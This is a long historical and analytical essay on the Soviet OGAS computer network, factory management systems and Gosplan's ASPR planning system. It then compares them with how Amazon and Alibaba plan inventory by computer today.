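Mamali reports that Glushkov also wanted to replace paper money with an "electronic receipt", in keeping with Marx's expectation of a communist society without money. He wanted the state to keep a file on every worker, too. Similar ideas survived in the 1980 version, which provided for cashless payment for all citizens' purchases and for computerised medical and employment records.

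### Five years of redrafting

The Presidium of the Council of Ministers, the government's inner cabinet, rejected the design and sent it to TsSU and other agencies for revision. Kuteinikov dates the decision to July 1965, while Glushkova and Zhabin put it in November 1964, a month after Khrushchev's fall. Kuteinikov worked from government files, so his date is probably more reliable.

Whichever date is correct, the government soon dismantled the administrative structure the network was designed for. In the autumn of 1965 it abolished the regional councils and restored the ministries. The network now had to serve several dozen central agencies instead of a single council overseeing the regions, and officials removed the word "unified" from its name.

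Some economists had also turned against the network. Evsei Liberman, Viktor Belkin and Igor Birman supported the reform of 1965, which gave profit a larger role. According to Glushkova and Zhabin, they argued that the network was a doubtful project that would cost 20 billion roubles, whereas their reform would cost no more than the paper for printing the decree. Kuteinikov gives the designers' own estimate as 5 billion. Either sum was far more than the government was spending on computers. In September 1969 the minister for instrument-making complained to the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, that his ministry had been promised an extra 68 million roubles for building work in 1969 and 1970, but that Gosplan had so far allocated only 12 million.

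Starovsky, who had rejected Kantorovich's methods in 1944 and 1954, still headed TsSU, and he objected to Glushkov's design too. TsSU proposed building the network from its own data-processing stations. These might have produced statistics faster, but the proposal included nothing to help anyone choose between plans. The Politburo regularly asked Gosplan to work out alternative solutions to economic problems, so Gosplan had little use for a system that only produced statistics.

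Gosplan examined TsSU's draft in the autumn of 1966 and proposed its own scheme, which would give every ministry computers for its existing work. Kuteinikov considers both versions the opposite of what the scientists had intended, because neither would have automated the management of the economy. Meanwhile, Glushkov's team worked on systems for single factories.

### The Politburo meeting

Soviet leaders revived the project in the late 1960s after learning that the United States was about to start up ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet later grew. In April 1969 the Party's Central Committee told the agencies to prepare proposals for using computers in management, and Vladimir Kirillin, head of the State Committee for Science and Technology, led a commission to work on them.

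The Politburo considered the network plan in the autumn of 1970. Bodrova and Kalinov date the decision to 30 September, while Peters's essay *The Soviet InterNyet* dates Glushkov's arrival at the Kremlin to the morning of 1 October. Kuteinikov compared Glushkov's memoirs with the decree that followed and could only place the meeting between 28 September and 8 October. New East Digital Archive reports that Brezhnev and Kosygin had promised to back the plan, but by most accounts neither attended.

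In the best-known account of the meeting, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, described a poultry farm that had raised egg production by using a machine to turn the lights on and off and play music when a hen laid an egg. He was arguing that computers could be useful for much smaller jobs than running the economy.

The story comes from Glushkov, who also named Garbuzov, TsSU and Gosplan as his main opponents. He recorded his *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* in January 1982, more than eleven years after the meeting. According to the Ukrainian edition, he dictated them in hospital shortly before he died. Kuteinikov could not obtain the records of discussions at the top of the Party and government, so nobody has been able to check Glushkov's account against the minutes.

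The decisions are better documented. Glushkov had asked for a state committee for the improvement of management and a research centre of 10 to 15 institutes. The Politburo gave him a directorate for computing within Kirillin's committee and a single institute, known as VNIIPOU. A decree of 8 October put this into effect. The Politburo had thus approved a much smaller organisation, without the authority to make ministries cooperate. Popular accounts often say, less accurately, that it refused to fund OGAS.

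The Party Congress of 1971 called for a national system, though historians have often written that it endorsed only local management systems. The relevant sentence in its directives begins with systems for branches, regional bodies and enterprises, but the rest of it, which Glushkova and Zhabin quote, sets the creation of a national system as the eventual aim. That system was to rest on a state network of computing centres and a unified automated communications network, much as Kitov and Kharkevich had proposed. But the local systems were to come first, and each ministry could begin without waiting for anyone else.

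### The compromise of 1980

VNIIPOU finished a full draft design in 1980, 17 years after the work began. It let agencies keep their own computing centres and added shared ones in the regions. Kuteinikov's figures, with the count of sites in the first design from Bodrova and Kalinov, show how much the network had changed:

| | Design of 1964 | Design of 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the network | One new state committee | Agencies keep their own systems |
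| Regional centres | About 200 | 200 |
| Local sites | About 20,000 terminals | 2,500 centres for groups of users and 22,500 for single users |
| Cost of the network | 5 billion roubles | 40 billion roubles |

Kuteinikov blames the compromise for the eightfold rise in cost. The figures at least partly fit this explanation. The number of sites rose by only a quarter, but the average cost per site rose from about 250,000 roubles to 1.6 million, as one would expect if agencies wanted their own computers instead of terminals connected to someone else's. The scientists may also have set their first estimate too low.

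Other estimates covered more than the network. Glushkova and Zhabin report that the designers estimated that the whole system would cost 75 billion roubles up to 1990, equal to 5.8 per cent of all state budget spending in the previous five years. Automating every part of the economy would have cost 150 to 180 billion, and adding scientific information and public services would have brought the total to at most 200 billion. The designers expected benefits of 75 to 105 billion roubles by 1990 and said the investment would pay for itself in 1.2 years.

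The completed part of the network did little to support this forecast. Kuteinikov puts the average benefit from one regional centre at about 2 million roubles, so two hundred such centres would have brought in 400 million. Even if this was a yearly figure, the total over ten years would have been only 4 billion, and nearly all of the expected gain would have had to come from elsewhere.

In the 1980 design, enterprises and ministries would send data from their computers to regional centres, which would store it and route messages between agencies. Gosplan would start with the final products it wanted, use input-output models to calculate the total output they required, and divide this among the branches as targets. Planners would use the same models to find where capacity, labour or materials fell short, and direct investment there. During the year, computers would compare actual output with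 the plan so that managers could correct deviations.

Glushkov had tried to protect the system against another reorganisation like the one in 1965. Under principles he published in 1974, if an enterprise moved to a different ministry, only its entry in the network's records would change. But the 1980 system mainly supplied information to existing agencies, whereas he had wanted to change how they worked. Glushkova (his daughter) and Zhabin think it telling that he did not sign the design, although he was the project's scientific head.

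Construction of the regional centres started only in the late 1970s. In December 1978 computers in Moscow, Riga, Kiev, Tashkent and Tomsk exchanged data, which showed that Soviet engineers could connect machines over long distances. The 21 finished centres served more than 2,000 enterprises and organisations. The 1986 Party Congress no longer mentioned a national system in its plans for improving management, and a 1987 law gave enterprises much more freedom to plan their own output. By then, cheap personal computers had also made the large shared centres out of date.

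### Who or what stopped it?

Gerovitch and Peters attribute the failure mainly to conflict between agencies. Gerovitch's 2008 article focuses on the politics behind seemingly technical proposals and on the relationship between information and power, according to its abstract in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*. In *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (2009), Peters partly blames "unregulated bureaucratic competition" and fights over resources. In his later book, he calls the command economy "hierarchical on paper and heterarchical in practice", meaning that several authorities competed and none had final authority.

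Suppose a ministry's factories could make 1,050 pumps, but it told Gosplan that they could make 1,000. It would then have 50 pumps to spare when it bargained over the target. The ministry might lose that margin if Gosplan could read the factories' own records. The economist Grigory Khanin, whom Kuteinikov cites, thinks the bureaucracy had still more to fear, because scientists with access to the network could have discovered gigantic distortions in the national statistics.

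Safronov disputes part of this account. In *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* (2022), he argues that officials did not oppose the idea of computerising planning. The developers had weak machines and little software, older planners distrusted them, and much of national planning was hard to turn into an algorithm. Each agency also interpreted the project to suit itself and wanted to lead it. He concludes that the main obstacle was "the lack of command in the command economy".

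The evidence on officials' attitude to computers favours Safronov. Kuteinikov counts 6,900 automated management systems set up between 1966 and June 1984, about 3,200 of which belonged to government agencies. The Party leadership also wanted a computing centre. Pivovarov (2023), in *Из истории создания Информационно-вычислительного центра ЦК КПСС* ("From the history of the Central Committee's information and computing centre"), dates the decision to create one to the end of 1969 or the beginning of 1970, months before the Politburo heard Glushkov.

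In *Technology and Decision Making*, Conyngham (1980) also saw no sign that the leadership had abandoned the project. He called OGAS the most important large-scale effort of the previous decade to strengthen the control of Soviet economic management. He described it as "the technological variant of reform", a successor to the failed reform of 1965. Leaders who did not want to give enterprises more freedom could hope that computers would make central control work better. Kuteinikov likewise connects the project's revival in 1970 with the retreat from the 1965 reform.

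But agencies could welcome computers and still reject a common network. Gerovitch and Peters have a stronger case here, and Kuteinikov's archival research supports them. Kuteinikov identifies the agencies' interests as the main obstacle to the project, because they insisted on having their own systems inside the national one. He adds that the sources do not fully show who supported or opposed the project, or what the leaders' motives were. The TsSU and Gosplan drafts show what each agency wanted, but the reasons for the rejection in 1965 remain partly a guess.

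Gosplan's conduct fits both explanations. *The Gosplan Automated Planning System as a Necessary Step* (Safronov, 2019) describes how Gosplan began with its own computer system, the ASPR, as an internal project, which let it keep other agencies out. Once the system was running, Gosplan pointed to the results and pressed the other agencies to connect their systems to it, so that OGAS would grow around the ASPR. Gosplan therefore resisted a national network under Glushkov or TsSU and later promoted one with itself at the centre.

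Historians still disagree about whether the network could have worked if the agencies had cooperated. In the mid-1960s it almost certainly could not have worked on the scale Glushkov proposed. Giving three computers to each of the 200 regional centres would have taken about two fifths of the 1,470 computers the country had in 1967. The designers also assumed that mathematicians would soon be able to optimise a national plan. Ministers therefore had good reason to refuse in 1965, even if some mainly wanted to protect their own agencies.

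The shortage of machines explains less about the following decade. By 1976 the country had more than 25,000 computers, about as many as the 1980 design had centres, although many were small. The 1978 link between five cities showed that some of these computers could have formed a working network. By then, however, the agencies had installed most of the machines in systems they had planned separately.

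A government with firm control of its ministries could have ordered them to share computers and use common standards. The Politburo instead gave the task to a directorate inside one state committee, which had no power over the ministries. In 1980, the designers were still complaining that no single body set computer policy. They listed five bodies that shared the work, including Gosplan, the Academy of Sciences and the electronics ministry. Safronov's phrase about the lack of command fits this well, but it is also close to what Peters means by unregulated competition.

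ARPANET avoided most of these conflicts because it had a more limited purpose. Kuteinikov contrasts the long Soviet negotiations with the American decision to start building a network for the defence department. ARPANET let universities, government agencies and defence sites exchange data without requiring anyone to change how the economy worked. Glushkova and Zhabin reject the popular description of OGAS as a Soviet internet, because its purpose was to manage the economy through electronic documents and payments. Soviet scientists could perhaps have built a research network with far less opposition, but it would not have helped Gosplan plan the economy.

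### The same reports, sent faster

If OGAS had been built, it would have helped most where paperwork slowed planning. A network could have sent out the annual plan in a day instead of three weeks, which might have left time for another round of proposals and replies. But a link between Gosplan and a few dozen ministries would have been enough for much of this, and faster messages would not have ended the arguments over targets.

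The network could also have pressed agencies to agree on common codes and definitions. The separate systems of the 1970s made it easier for each agency to keep its own.

Getting accurate reports was a harder problem. Glushkov's 1974 principles required enterprises to supply complete, objective and timely data. A network could make the data timely, but it could not stop a director from hiding steel. In the earlier example, ten factories held 200 tonnes of spare steel between them and needed only 40. If each director had reported only 2 tonnes, the network would have shown planners a shortage of 20 tonnes when the factories really had a surplus of 160.

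Sending figures directly from factories to Moscow would have made it harder for ministries to alter them on the way, but factory directors would still have had their own reasons to understate capacity. Kuteinikov similarly writes that an automated system could supply information and calculate accurately, but could not by itself give enterprises a reason to become more productive.

Electronic payments would have given planners another record to check against the reports, though this would not have helped in cases like the Ovruch potatoes or the Uzbek cotton, where the state had paid for goods that did not exist. Payments in shops would have been a better source of information, because customers had no plan to fulfil. Their timing would also have shown differences in demand that yearly sales figures concealed. A shop that sells 1,000 pairs of boots in two days could clearly have sold many more,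 while one that takes two months to sell them may have had about the right number. But more exact figures would not have given planners the factories, leather or foreign currency to make more boots.

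## What did the installed computers change?

While agencies argued over the national network, ministries and factories installed separate systems of their own. By the end of 1985 they had set up 8,662. The Russian abbreviation was ASU, for "automated management system", and it covered everything from payroll programs to computers that controlled machinery. Nakae (1988), in *ソビエト経済計画・管理の情報システム化* ("Computerising Soviet economic planning and management"), gives the official counts for each five-year period:

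| Type of system | 1966–70 | 1971–75 | 1976–80 | 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise management | 151 | 838 | 389 | 296 |
| Control of production processes | 170 | 564 | 1,306 | 2,611 |
| Territorial bodies | 61 | 631 | 454 | 339 |
| Ministries and state committees | 19 | 168 | 92 | 60 |
| Other data processing | 13 | 108 | 133 | 259 |
| **Total** | **414** | **2,309** | **2,374** | **3,565** |

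Spending rose throughout. The CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which an outside contractor wrote for the agency, puts it at 1 billion roubles in 1966–1970 and a projected 11 billion in 1981–1985. But the number of new enterprise systems peaked in the early 1970s. After that, most of the growth was in process control, where a computer helps run a machine or production line.

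The CIA study reports that 8.4 per cent of industrial enterprises had a management system by the end of 1985. This figure is too high because it also counts the systems of territorial bodies and the "other data processing" in the table. Nakae counts only enterprise systems and arrives at 3.7 per cent. Large factories were much more likely to have a system, so the systems covered a larger share of output than either percentage.

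### Payrolls, parts and stocks

The average enterprise system of the early 1980s handled 34 tasks. By Nakae's figures, about 22 per cent of these concerned the day-to-day running of production, 14.5 per cent its technical preparation, 13 per cent planning and 12 per cent bookkeeping. The rest included supplies, sales, quality and staff.

Suppose a factory had to make 12,000 radios in a year. The computer multiplied that target by the parts list for one radio to find how many of each part the factory needed, and used the norms to work out the materials. It then divided the work by month and workshop. During the year, clerks typed in figures from paper forms, and the computer printed lists of what each workshop had finished, what was in stock and how much of the plan remained.

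Hardly any of this was interactive. If a norm allowed 2 kilograms of metal per part, the computer would schedule 500 parts from a tonne. A foreman who needed only 1.9 kilograms might make 526, but the schedule would stay at 500 until somebody got the norm changed.

Most of the computing was routine. In the 1970s, accounting took up 40 to 50 per cent of the calculations and planning about 40 per cent, according to the CIA study. "Planning" mostly meant working out a factory's annual targets from the figures its ministry sent down. Optimisation remained rare. Specialists had created 22 models for the construction industry, but only two had been put to practical use a decade later.

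Computers could at least redo the arithmetic when a plan changed. At one electromechanical factory in Moscow, the annual plan filled more than 8,000 documents with about 4 million items of data. Recalculating a plan of this size by hand took three to four months, so when a ministry changed its targets during the year, the factory could not adjust the rest of its plan to match.

### How much did the systems save?

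Officially, the computers paid for themselves in little more than a year. Nakae cites a Soviet survey of 1,069 enterprises whose systems came from an association under the instrument-making ministry. A system installed in 1981–1985 cost 800,000 roubles on average. It supposedly cut the factory's costs by 450,000 roubles a year and added 200,000 in profit from extra output. The combined gain of 650,000 roubles a year gives the survey's payback time of 1.2 years.

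This calculation could overstate the computer's benefits. It compared a factory with its own position in a base year, so growth that would have happened anyway could count as a benefit of the system. It also relied on standard indicators, such as a 40 to 50 per cent fall in working time lost through bad organisation. Some calculations included the savings customers were expected to make from a better product.

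Developers also estimated larger savings than users did. In one branch of machine-building, the two groups nearly agreed on what the same systems had cost, but the developers' estimate of the reduction in production costs was almost twice the users'. If the 450,000 roubles in the larger survey were overstated to the same degree, and if none of the extra output was due to the computer, the payback time would be about three and a half years instead of 1.2. Nakae would count only direct effects, such as cheaper office work or fewer staff.

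Fedorenko, the director of TsEMI, made the bolder claim that optimisation models reduced unit costs by 5 to 7 per cent and capital spending by 8 to 10 per cent. The CIA study found the evidence for savings in production management inconclusive and called most of the calculations "at best problematical, and at worst, deliberate distortions". It accepted that the systems had made data processing more efficient at many enterprises, though at some, partial automation had complicated the paperwork. The contractor worked largely from Soviet publications, so the study is a careful reading of what Soviet specialists admitted rather than an independent measurement of factories.

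### Production by the minute, supplies by the quarter

The television factory in Lvov had one of the best-known computer systems in the country. It monitored production and was designed to time supplies to the minute, but delivery planning was accurate only to within three or four months. The time workers lost barely changed, although by the standard indicators a system should have cut it by almost half.

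The planning calendar caused similar trouble elsewhere. Most enterprises had to request metals 125 days before the year began, but learned what they would have to produce only about a month before it. A computer could calculate exactly how much metal a plan required, but the factory had to guess the plan when it made its request.

A better calculation was also of little use if the ministry ignored it. The Barnaul Radio Factory reportedly raised production by 7 per cent through optimal planning, yet its ministry kept cutting the factory's requests for materials even when accurate computer reports supported them. In the oil industry, optimal schedules were unrelated to the official targets, and workers followed the targets because their bonuses depended on them. A project to use less metal in pipes made the producers' results look worse, and customers did not want the resulting mix of pipes.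 One Soviet specialist concluded that only the institute that had proposed the method profited from it.

The fishing ministry reached a workable compromise by letting trawler captains choose plans that were 3 to 4 per cent better than the traditional ones but 7 to 8 per cent worse than the optimum. According to the CIA study, the most successful models helped directors stay close to their existing targets.

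Directors had reasons to fear a system that worked well. A director who wanted spare steel could overstate how much each part required, but in a shared database the false figure would also distort the production schedule and the accounts. Linked records could also reveal undeserved wages paid to workers left idle when supplies failed. In older systems each set of tasks had its own files, which made such practices easier to hide. Directors could therefore benefit from keeping the files separate without openly opposing computers.

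Poor equipment made all this worse. In the mid-1980s the most common large computers still broke down about once a week, and the ministries that built them serviced only a minority of them. But by then users no longer named hardware and software as their main concerns. The CIA study concluded that the incentives around the computers had done more harm than technical faults, which is consistent with the cases from Lvov and the oil industry.

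### Gosplan's own system

The ASPR, Gosplan's Automated System of Plan Calculations, was meant to improve the national plan itself. Work on it began in the late 1960s and expanded rapidly after 1970. Kushnirsky, whose institute took part, described more than fifty subsystems on three levels:

1. The top level drew up the summary national plan.
2. The middle level dealt with matters that cut across industries, such as labour, investment, costs and the balances of materials.
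3. The lowest level had subsystems for separate industries and other branches of the economy.

In the earlier steel example, a subsystem for machine-building would calculate how much steel its factories needed. The middle level would add the needs of construction and exports and report the shortage of 5 million tonnes. The top level would then decide whether to change the output of machines, the building programme or something else, and the new figures would go back down.

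For this to work, figures had to pass from one subsystem to another. In the first version of the ASPR, they did not pass directly between computers, and staff still had to process some of them by hand. Nikolai Lebedinskii, the system's chief designer and a deputy chairman of Gosplan, admitted that his teams had solved their problems separately, with incompatible methods and no common database. Gosplan's departments also had their own reasons not to share figures. Grebnev recalls that each department guarded its information and bartered it with the others almost routinely.

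The designers also reduced the role of optimisation, which they had at first promised would replace most planning calculations. By the time Kushnirsky wrote in 1981, the head of the Gosplan section in charge of the ASPR expected 90 per cent of the work for annual plans to be direct calculation, meaning the adding, multiplying and sorting that planners already did. He still intended to use optimisation for 35 per cent of the calculations in five-year plans and 43 per cent in longer ones. Kushnirsky doubted these percentages, but thought the admission about annual plans important because those were the plans enterprises had to carry out.

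The first phase ended in 1977 with about 1,100 tasks in operation, a tenth of the number planned. At a conference in 1973, Kushnirsky had suggested that the designers start with a central subsystem for the plan's main indicators, so that everyone else would know what to connect to. One of the leading designers answered sharply that the design already included all the necessary subsystems. In 1980 Gosplan officially launched such a central subsystem, called the "central complex". Its designers then had to redefine many of the problems they had already solved separately.

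Kushnirsky wrote as a disappointed insider. When he reviewed some of the project's documents between 1976 and 1978, he found them so poor that he could hardly tell what they were for. He described the ASPR as a typical large and ineffective Soviet project, which hundreds of organisations kept going partly because it paid for their research. But he finished writing in 1981, before anybody had tried the central complex.

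### A chart with 5,000 operations

Kushnirsky had observed the failure of an earlier method more closely. In 1966 the Council of Ministers ordered ministries to adopt network planning, known in the West as PERT. Its users list every operation in a project, how long each will take and which others must come first. The chain of dependent operations that takes the longest determines the earliest possible finishing date.

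If collecting the ministries' requests takes 30 days, preparing the balances 40 and drafting the plan 20, and each step has to wait for the one before, the plan takes 90 days. Each day's delay in collecting the requests makes the plan a day late. A forecast that takes ten days and is needed only for the drafting can start as late as day 60 without delaying the plan. Managers who know this can concentrate on the requests.

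Kushnirsky's group drew a network planning chart for the Ukrainian Gosplan, showing more than 5,000 operations involved in making the republic's plan. The group reported progress to the department in charge, but the work gradually fell behind the chart's dates, and the chart soon lost its value. Kushnirsky nevertheless received a document certifying that the method had been introduced and that the experiment was a success. The Ukrainian Gosplan did not use network planning again.

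Builders had little success with it either. A site manager could see from a chart that the foundations were urgent and still have no cement to lay them. The few experiments that worked were on special projects with priority for materials and equipment.

The certificate gives reason to doubt the official statistics, because an organisation could count a system as introduced even if nobody was using it. In its study, the CIA also suspected that the totals included some enterprise systems that barely functioned.

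### The designers' case

The central complex did come into use. V. V. Shcherbinkin and Yakov Urinson, who helped build it, described the results in a 1986 article, translated in JPRS's *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology* (1987). The complex joined 258 tasks in 37 Gosplan departments. All the tasks used the same list of 218 industrial and 17 agricultural products, so a figure from one department meant the same thing in another.

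The complex worked in rounds. The general departments first used a small model of the economy to propose growth rates for its main branches. A more detailed model, based on an input-output table, turned these into figures for about 200 products. The industrial departments compared the figures with the ministries' proposals and sent back corrections, other departments checked the balances, and the general departments recalculated. This resembled the exchange Kornai had wanted between the centre and the branches, but most of it took place inside Gosplan.

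Planners tested the complex between March and November 1983, and 220 of the 254 tasks in the trial were completed. Gosplan then used it to prepare the guidelines for 1986–1990 and alternative drafts of the five-year plan. Planners had rarely had time to compare alternatives by hand, so this use is the best evidence that the ASPR affected their work.

Nakae adds that the plan for 1986–1990 was approved months earlier in its cycle than the previous one, despite late changes by the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the replacement of Gosplan's chairman. He takes this as a sign that the computers had sped up the work. They may well have, but the date of approval also depended on how quickly politicians settled their disagreements.

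The complex still mainly processed data, and only about a tenth of its tasks used mathematical models. Shcherbinkin and Urinson also admitted that it took little account of new technology or finance, and that many departments were not ready to study how much of a product the economy needed. Officials ran 128 of the 199 industrial tasks on small computers, which exchanged data with the large ones on magnetic tape. The designers called this arrangement unsatisfactory.

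Historians judge the result differently. Safronov sees the ASPR as a necessary step, limited partly by weak computers. *The Failure of Automated System of Planning Calculations (ASPC)* (2022) instead blames Gosplan for choosing the wrong theory and method, and concludes that the project was never properly completed. The record of the 1980s supports Safronov at least in that the system did more than Kushnirsky expected. But it did not do what its founders had promised, since planners still made the plan by their old methods and used the models for additional information.

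### The old procedure, only faster

Kushnirsky thought the designers had little choice. Gosplan would pay only for programs that followed its existing methods. A program for allocating supplies, for example, had to reproduce every feature of the allocation system, including the ones economists criticised. If a market had replaced that system, the program would have become useless.

The Ukrainian Gosplan's version of the ASPR shows what planners could gain from such programs. In another article that JPRS translated, M. T. Matveyev and V. V. Kiyan explained how a planner could change one figure on a screen and see the old and new values of every figure that depended on it. If the planner accepted the results, the computer went back through the figures that the changed one depended on and prompted for corrections until everything agreed again.

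In the steel example, a planner who ordered more steel could have followed the corrections through coal and back to steel in one sitting, if the figures were in the same system.

But the planner could just as easily have closed the gap by typing in a lower norm for machine-building. The screen would then have shown a balance, although the factories would still have needed the missing steel. The program could check only whether the figures agreed with one another, not whether a factory could work to the new norm.

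The economist Viktor Danilov-Danilyan, once a supporter of optimal planning, reviewed twenty years of computerised management systems in 1986. Some designers had taken a "snapshot" of the existing management and automated whatever they could without changing it, which kept the old faults. Others had begun with a model of how management ought to work and expected the organisation to adapt, which produced systems that people did not want. In his view, the best projects had started from a need that the managers themselves recognised. He concluded that the main potential for improving management did not lie in automation.

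The computers considerably improved clerical work, which had involved cutting up tables by hand. By the mid-1980s, about half of the data for the draft annual plan reached Gosplan's computing centre on magnetic tape. According to Nakae, the planners of the Russian republic could produce all 6,600 pages of their summary five-year plan by computer, but they had not yet introduced mathematical models.

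Process control accounted for nearly three quarters of the systems installed from 1981 to 1985. A computer that regulates a machine can take readings from instruments and act on them at once, without waiting for a supplier or a ministry to agree. Cyberneticians had hoped to run the whole economy by this kind of feedback, but it spread fastest in controlling machines.

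## How do large firms plan by computer today, and when does it fail?

Large retailers now use computers to make many of the decisions that Soviet supply offices made on paper: how much of each product to order, where to keep it and how to deliver it. The best-documented case is the American company Amazon, whose researchers publish papers on their methods. Amazon forecasts demand for more than 400 million products every day. Its software then works out how to distribute tens of millions of products a week among its warehouses, according to *Amazon Supply Chain and Fulfillment*, a page from its cloud-computing arm, AWS.

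### How many kettles to order

Suppose Amazon sells a kettle and has to decide how many to stock until the next delivery (the figures here are invented). Its software forecasts sales of 100, but the right number to stock also depends on how far wrong that forecast might be. The software therefore estimates a range for demand, here from 50 to 150 kettles, with every number equally likely. Each kettle left over costs Amazon 2 in storage and tied-up money, and each customer who finds none left costs it 8 in lost profit.

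Consider the 130th kettle. There is an 80 per cent chance that it stays on the shelf, which costs 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average. There is a 20 per cent chance that a customer wants it, which saves 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The two amounts are equal, so this is the last kettle worth stocking. In general, the retailer should raise its stock until

probability that the stock is enough = cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of an unsold unit)

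Here that is 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8, so the retailer stocks to the 80th percentile of demand. Stocking more or less costs more on average:

| Kettles stocked | Average unsold | Average missed sales | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 125 |
| 120 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 85 |
| **130** | 32 | 2 | **80** |
| 140 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 85 |
| 150 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

This is the newsvendor problem, named after a street seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. A Soviet manager choosing a target under the 1971 bonus scheme had to strike a similar balance between promising too much and too little.

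A better forecast saves money even if average demand stays at 100. If demand can only be between 75 and 125, the 80th percentile falls to 115 kettles and the average cost falls to 40. Amazon says its latest forecasting model, which adds data such as weather and holidays to past sales, improved long-term national forecasts for deal events by 10 per cent, and regional forecasts for millions of popular items by 20 per cent. Amazon does not give the size of the earlier errors, so outsiders cannot work out how much stock this saved.

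One rule tested in *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) calculates both costs from prices. A missed sale costs the selling price minus the purchase cost. An unsold unit can still sell later, so it costs only what the money spent on it could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. If a kettle sells for 28 and costs 20, and money earns 10% over the period, the two costs are 8 and 2. The software forecasts the 50th and 90th percentiles of demand and fits a curve to estimate the others. If the target is 130 kettles and Amazon has 40 in the warehouse and 30 on the way, the software subtracts those 70 and orders 60.

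### Practising on past years

Real orders are harder to choose. Delivery times vary, and Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15 to 23 per cent of shoppers would wait for an item that was out of stock. The team therefore trained a neural network to choose order quantities directly, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the results of its decisions. The network practised on past years:

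1. The computer takes a product's record of demand, prices, costs and delivery times.
2. The network places an order each week, and the computer works out the stock, sales and profit that would have followed.
3. The computer calculates how a small change in each of the network's settings would have changed the total profit, and adjusts the settings to raise it.

This works only if a different order would have left demand and prices the same, which the researchers assumed.

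Past sales also understate demand when a product sells out, as the 1,000 pairs of boots did in the Soviet shop. An online retailer can estimate the missed sales from visits to the product's page. Suppose 10,000 visits led to 1,000 sales before the boots sold out, and the page had another 20,000 visits afterwards. At the same rate, those later visits would have led to another 2,000 sales, so demand was about 3,000 pairs. Madeka and colleagues used this method. It assumes that later visitors were as likely to buy as earlier ones, though some may have been the same people checking again.

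In a simulation covering 80,000 products and 19 weeks that it had not seen in training, the network earned 79 per cent of what a buyer with perfect foresight would have earned. A standard newsvendor rule earned 65 per cent, and an improved version of the rule earned 74 per cent.

The researchers then ran a real trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks, randomly assigning some to the network and leaving the others to the company's existing system. The products assigned to the network had about 12 per cent less stock, give or take 6 points. There was no statistically detectable change in revenue, but the researchers reported no range for that result, so a small loss is possible. Because both groups went through the same 26 weeks, the trial is much better evidence than the Soviet claims for factory computers, which compared a factory with its own past.

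Such networks do not always beat older rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that on standard test problems the networks matched good rules only after extensive tuning, and often did worse than specialised rules. Recent systems therefore combine the two. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, built known features of the best ordering policies into Amazon's networks. The Chinese retailer Alibaba uses a network that starts from the old practice of ordering up to a target level. According to *DeepStock* (2026), by October 2025 this network managed restocking for every product that Alibaba itself sold on its consumer platform.

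### Which warehouse, which van

Amazon also has to decide where to keep the kettles. Suppose customers in each of two regions, east and west, will order either 40 or 80 kettles, with equal probability and independently of the other region. Amazon puts 60 in each region's warehouse. If each warehouse serves only its own region, it runs 20 short half the time, so the two together miss 20 sales on average.

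If either warehouse can send kettles to the other region, the retailer can use a surplus in one to cover a shortage in the other. It then runs short only when both regions want 80. On average it misses 10 fewer sales and has 10 fewer kettles left over, which saves 100 at the earlier costs of 8 and 2. It also sends an average of 10 kettles a long way, which costs 30 if the longer trip adds 3 per kettle. If the retailer could forecast which region would want more, it could stock the kettles there from the start and save that 30 too.

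The last step is planning the delivery route. A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion orders. No program tries them all. Many start with a reasonable route and improve it by moving or swapping stops. But a route that is short on the map may lead to the wrong entrance, much as Gosplan's computer routed cement lorries over bridges too weak for them. Amazon tries to collect such local knowledge from satellite images, customers' instructions and drivers' delivery photographs. In a test that began in October 2024, its mapping system matched 2.8 million American flats to the right buildings and found convenient parking at 4 million addresses.

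### A price for warehouse space

Orders that make sense one at a time may not fit in the warehouse together. Suppose a microwave oven has the same forecast and costs as the kettle but takes up four units of space instead of one. The stocking rule calls for 130 of each, which would fill 650 units of space, but there is room for only 480.

The retailer can solve this with a shadow price. Suppose its software charges every product 1 for each unit of space it takes up. No money changes hands, but stocking another kettle now counts as costing 1 more and another microwave 4 more, whether or not they sell. The right percentile falls from 80 to 70 for kettles and to 40 for microwaves:

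| | Kettles | Microwaves | Space used | Average cost, without the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on space | 130 | 130 | 650 | 160 |
| Equal cuts | 96 | 96 | 480 | 276 |
| Charge of 1 per unit of space | 120 | 90 | 480 | 245 |

The charge causes the largest cuts in the product that takes up the most room. It also shows the value of expanding the warehouse, because one more unit of space would save about 1. Once the charge is known, the software can plan each product separately, even if there are 250,000 of them, so nobody has to compare kettles with microwaves directly.

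Finding the right charge is harder. Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, describe the usual method. The computer simulates the coming weeks, searches for charges at which the goods would just fit, and repeats this as new information arrives. Eisenach and colleagues call the charges from one such system "notoriously volatile". Shadow prices also jumped in Kornai's model of the Hungarian economy. The jumps matter because a buyer who orders today needs to know what space will cost when the goods arrive.

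The Amazon team trained a second neural network to forecast the charges. The company had only one history of warehouse limits to test it against, so the researchers generated 100 artificial ones. They then simulated a year of orders for 250,000 products, from May 2022 to May 2023:

| Who chooses the orders | Who sets the charges | Average excess over the limit | Weeks more than 10% over | Reward |
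|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Nobody | 31.4% | 42.2% | 102.1 |
| Neural network | Neural network | 2.4% | 10.7% | 100.7 |
| Standard rule | Nobody | 26.5% | 38.7% | 100.0 |
| Standard rule | Usual method | 5.3% | 17.6% | 99.1 |

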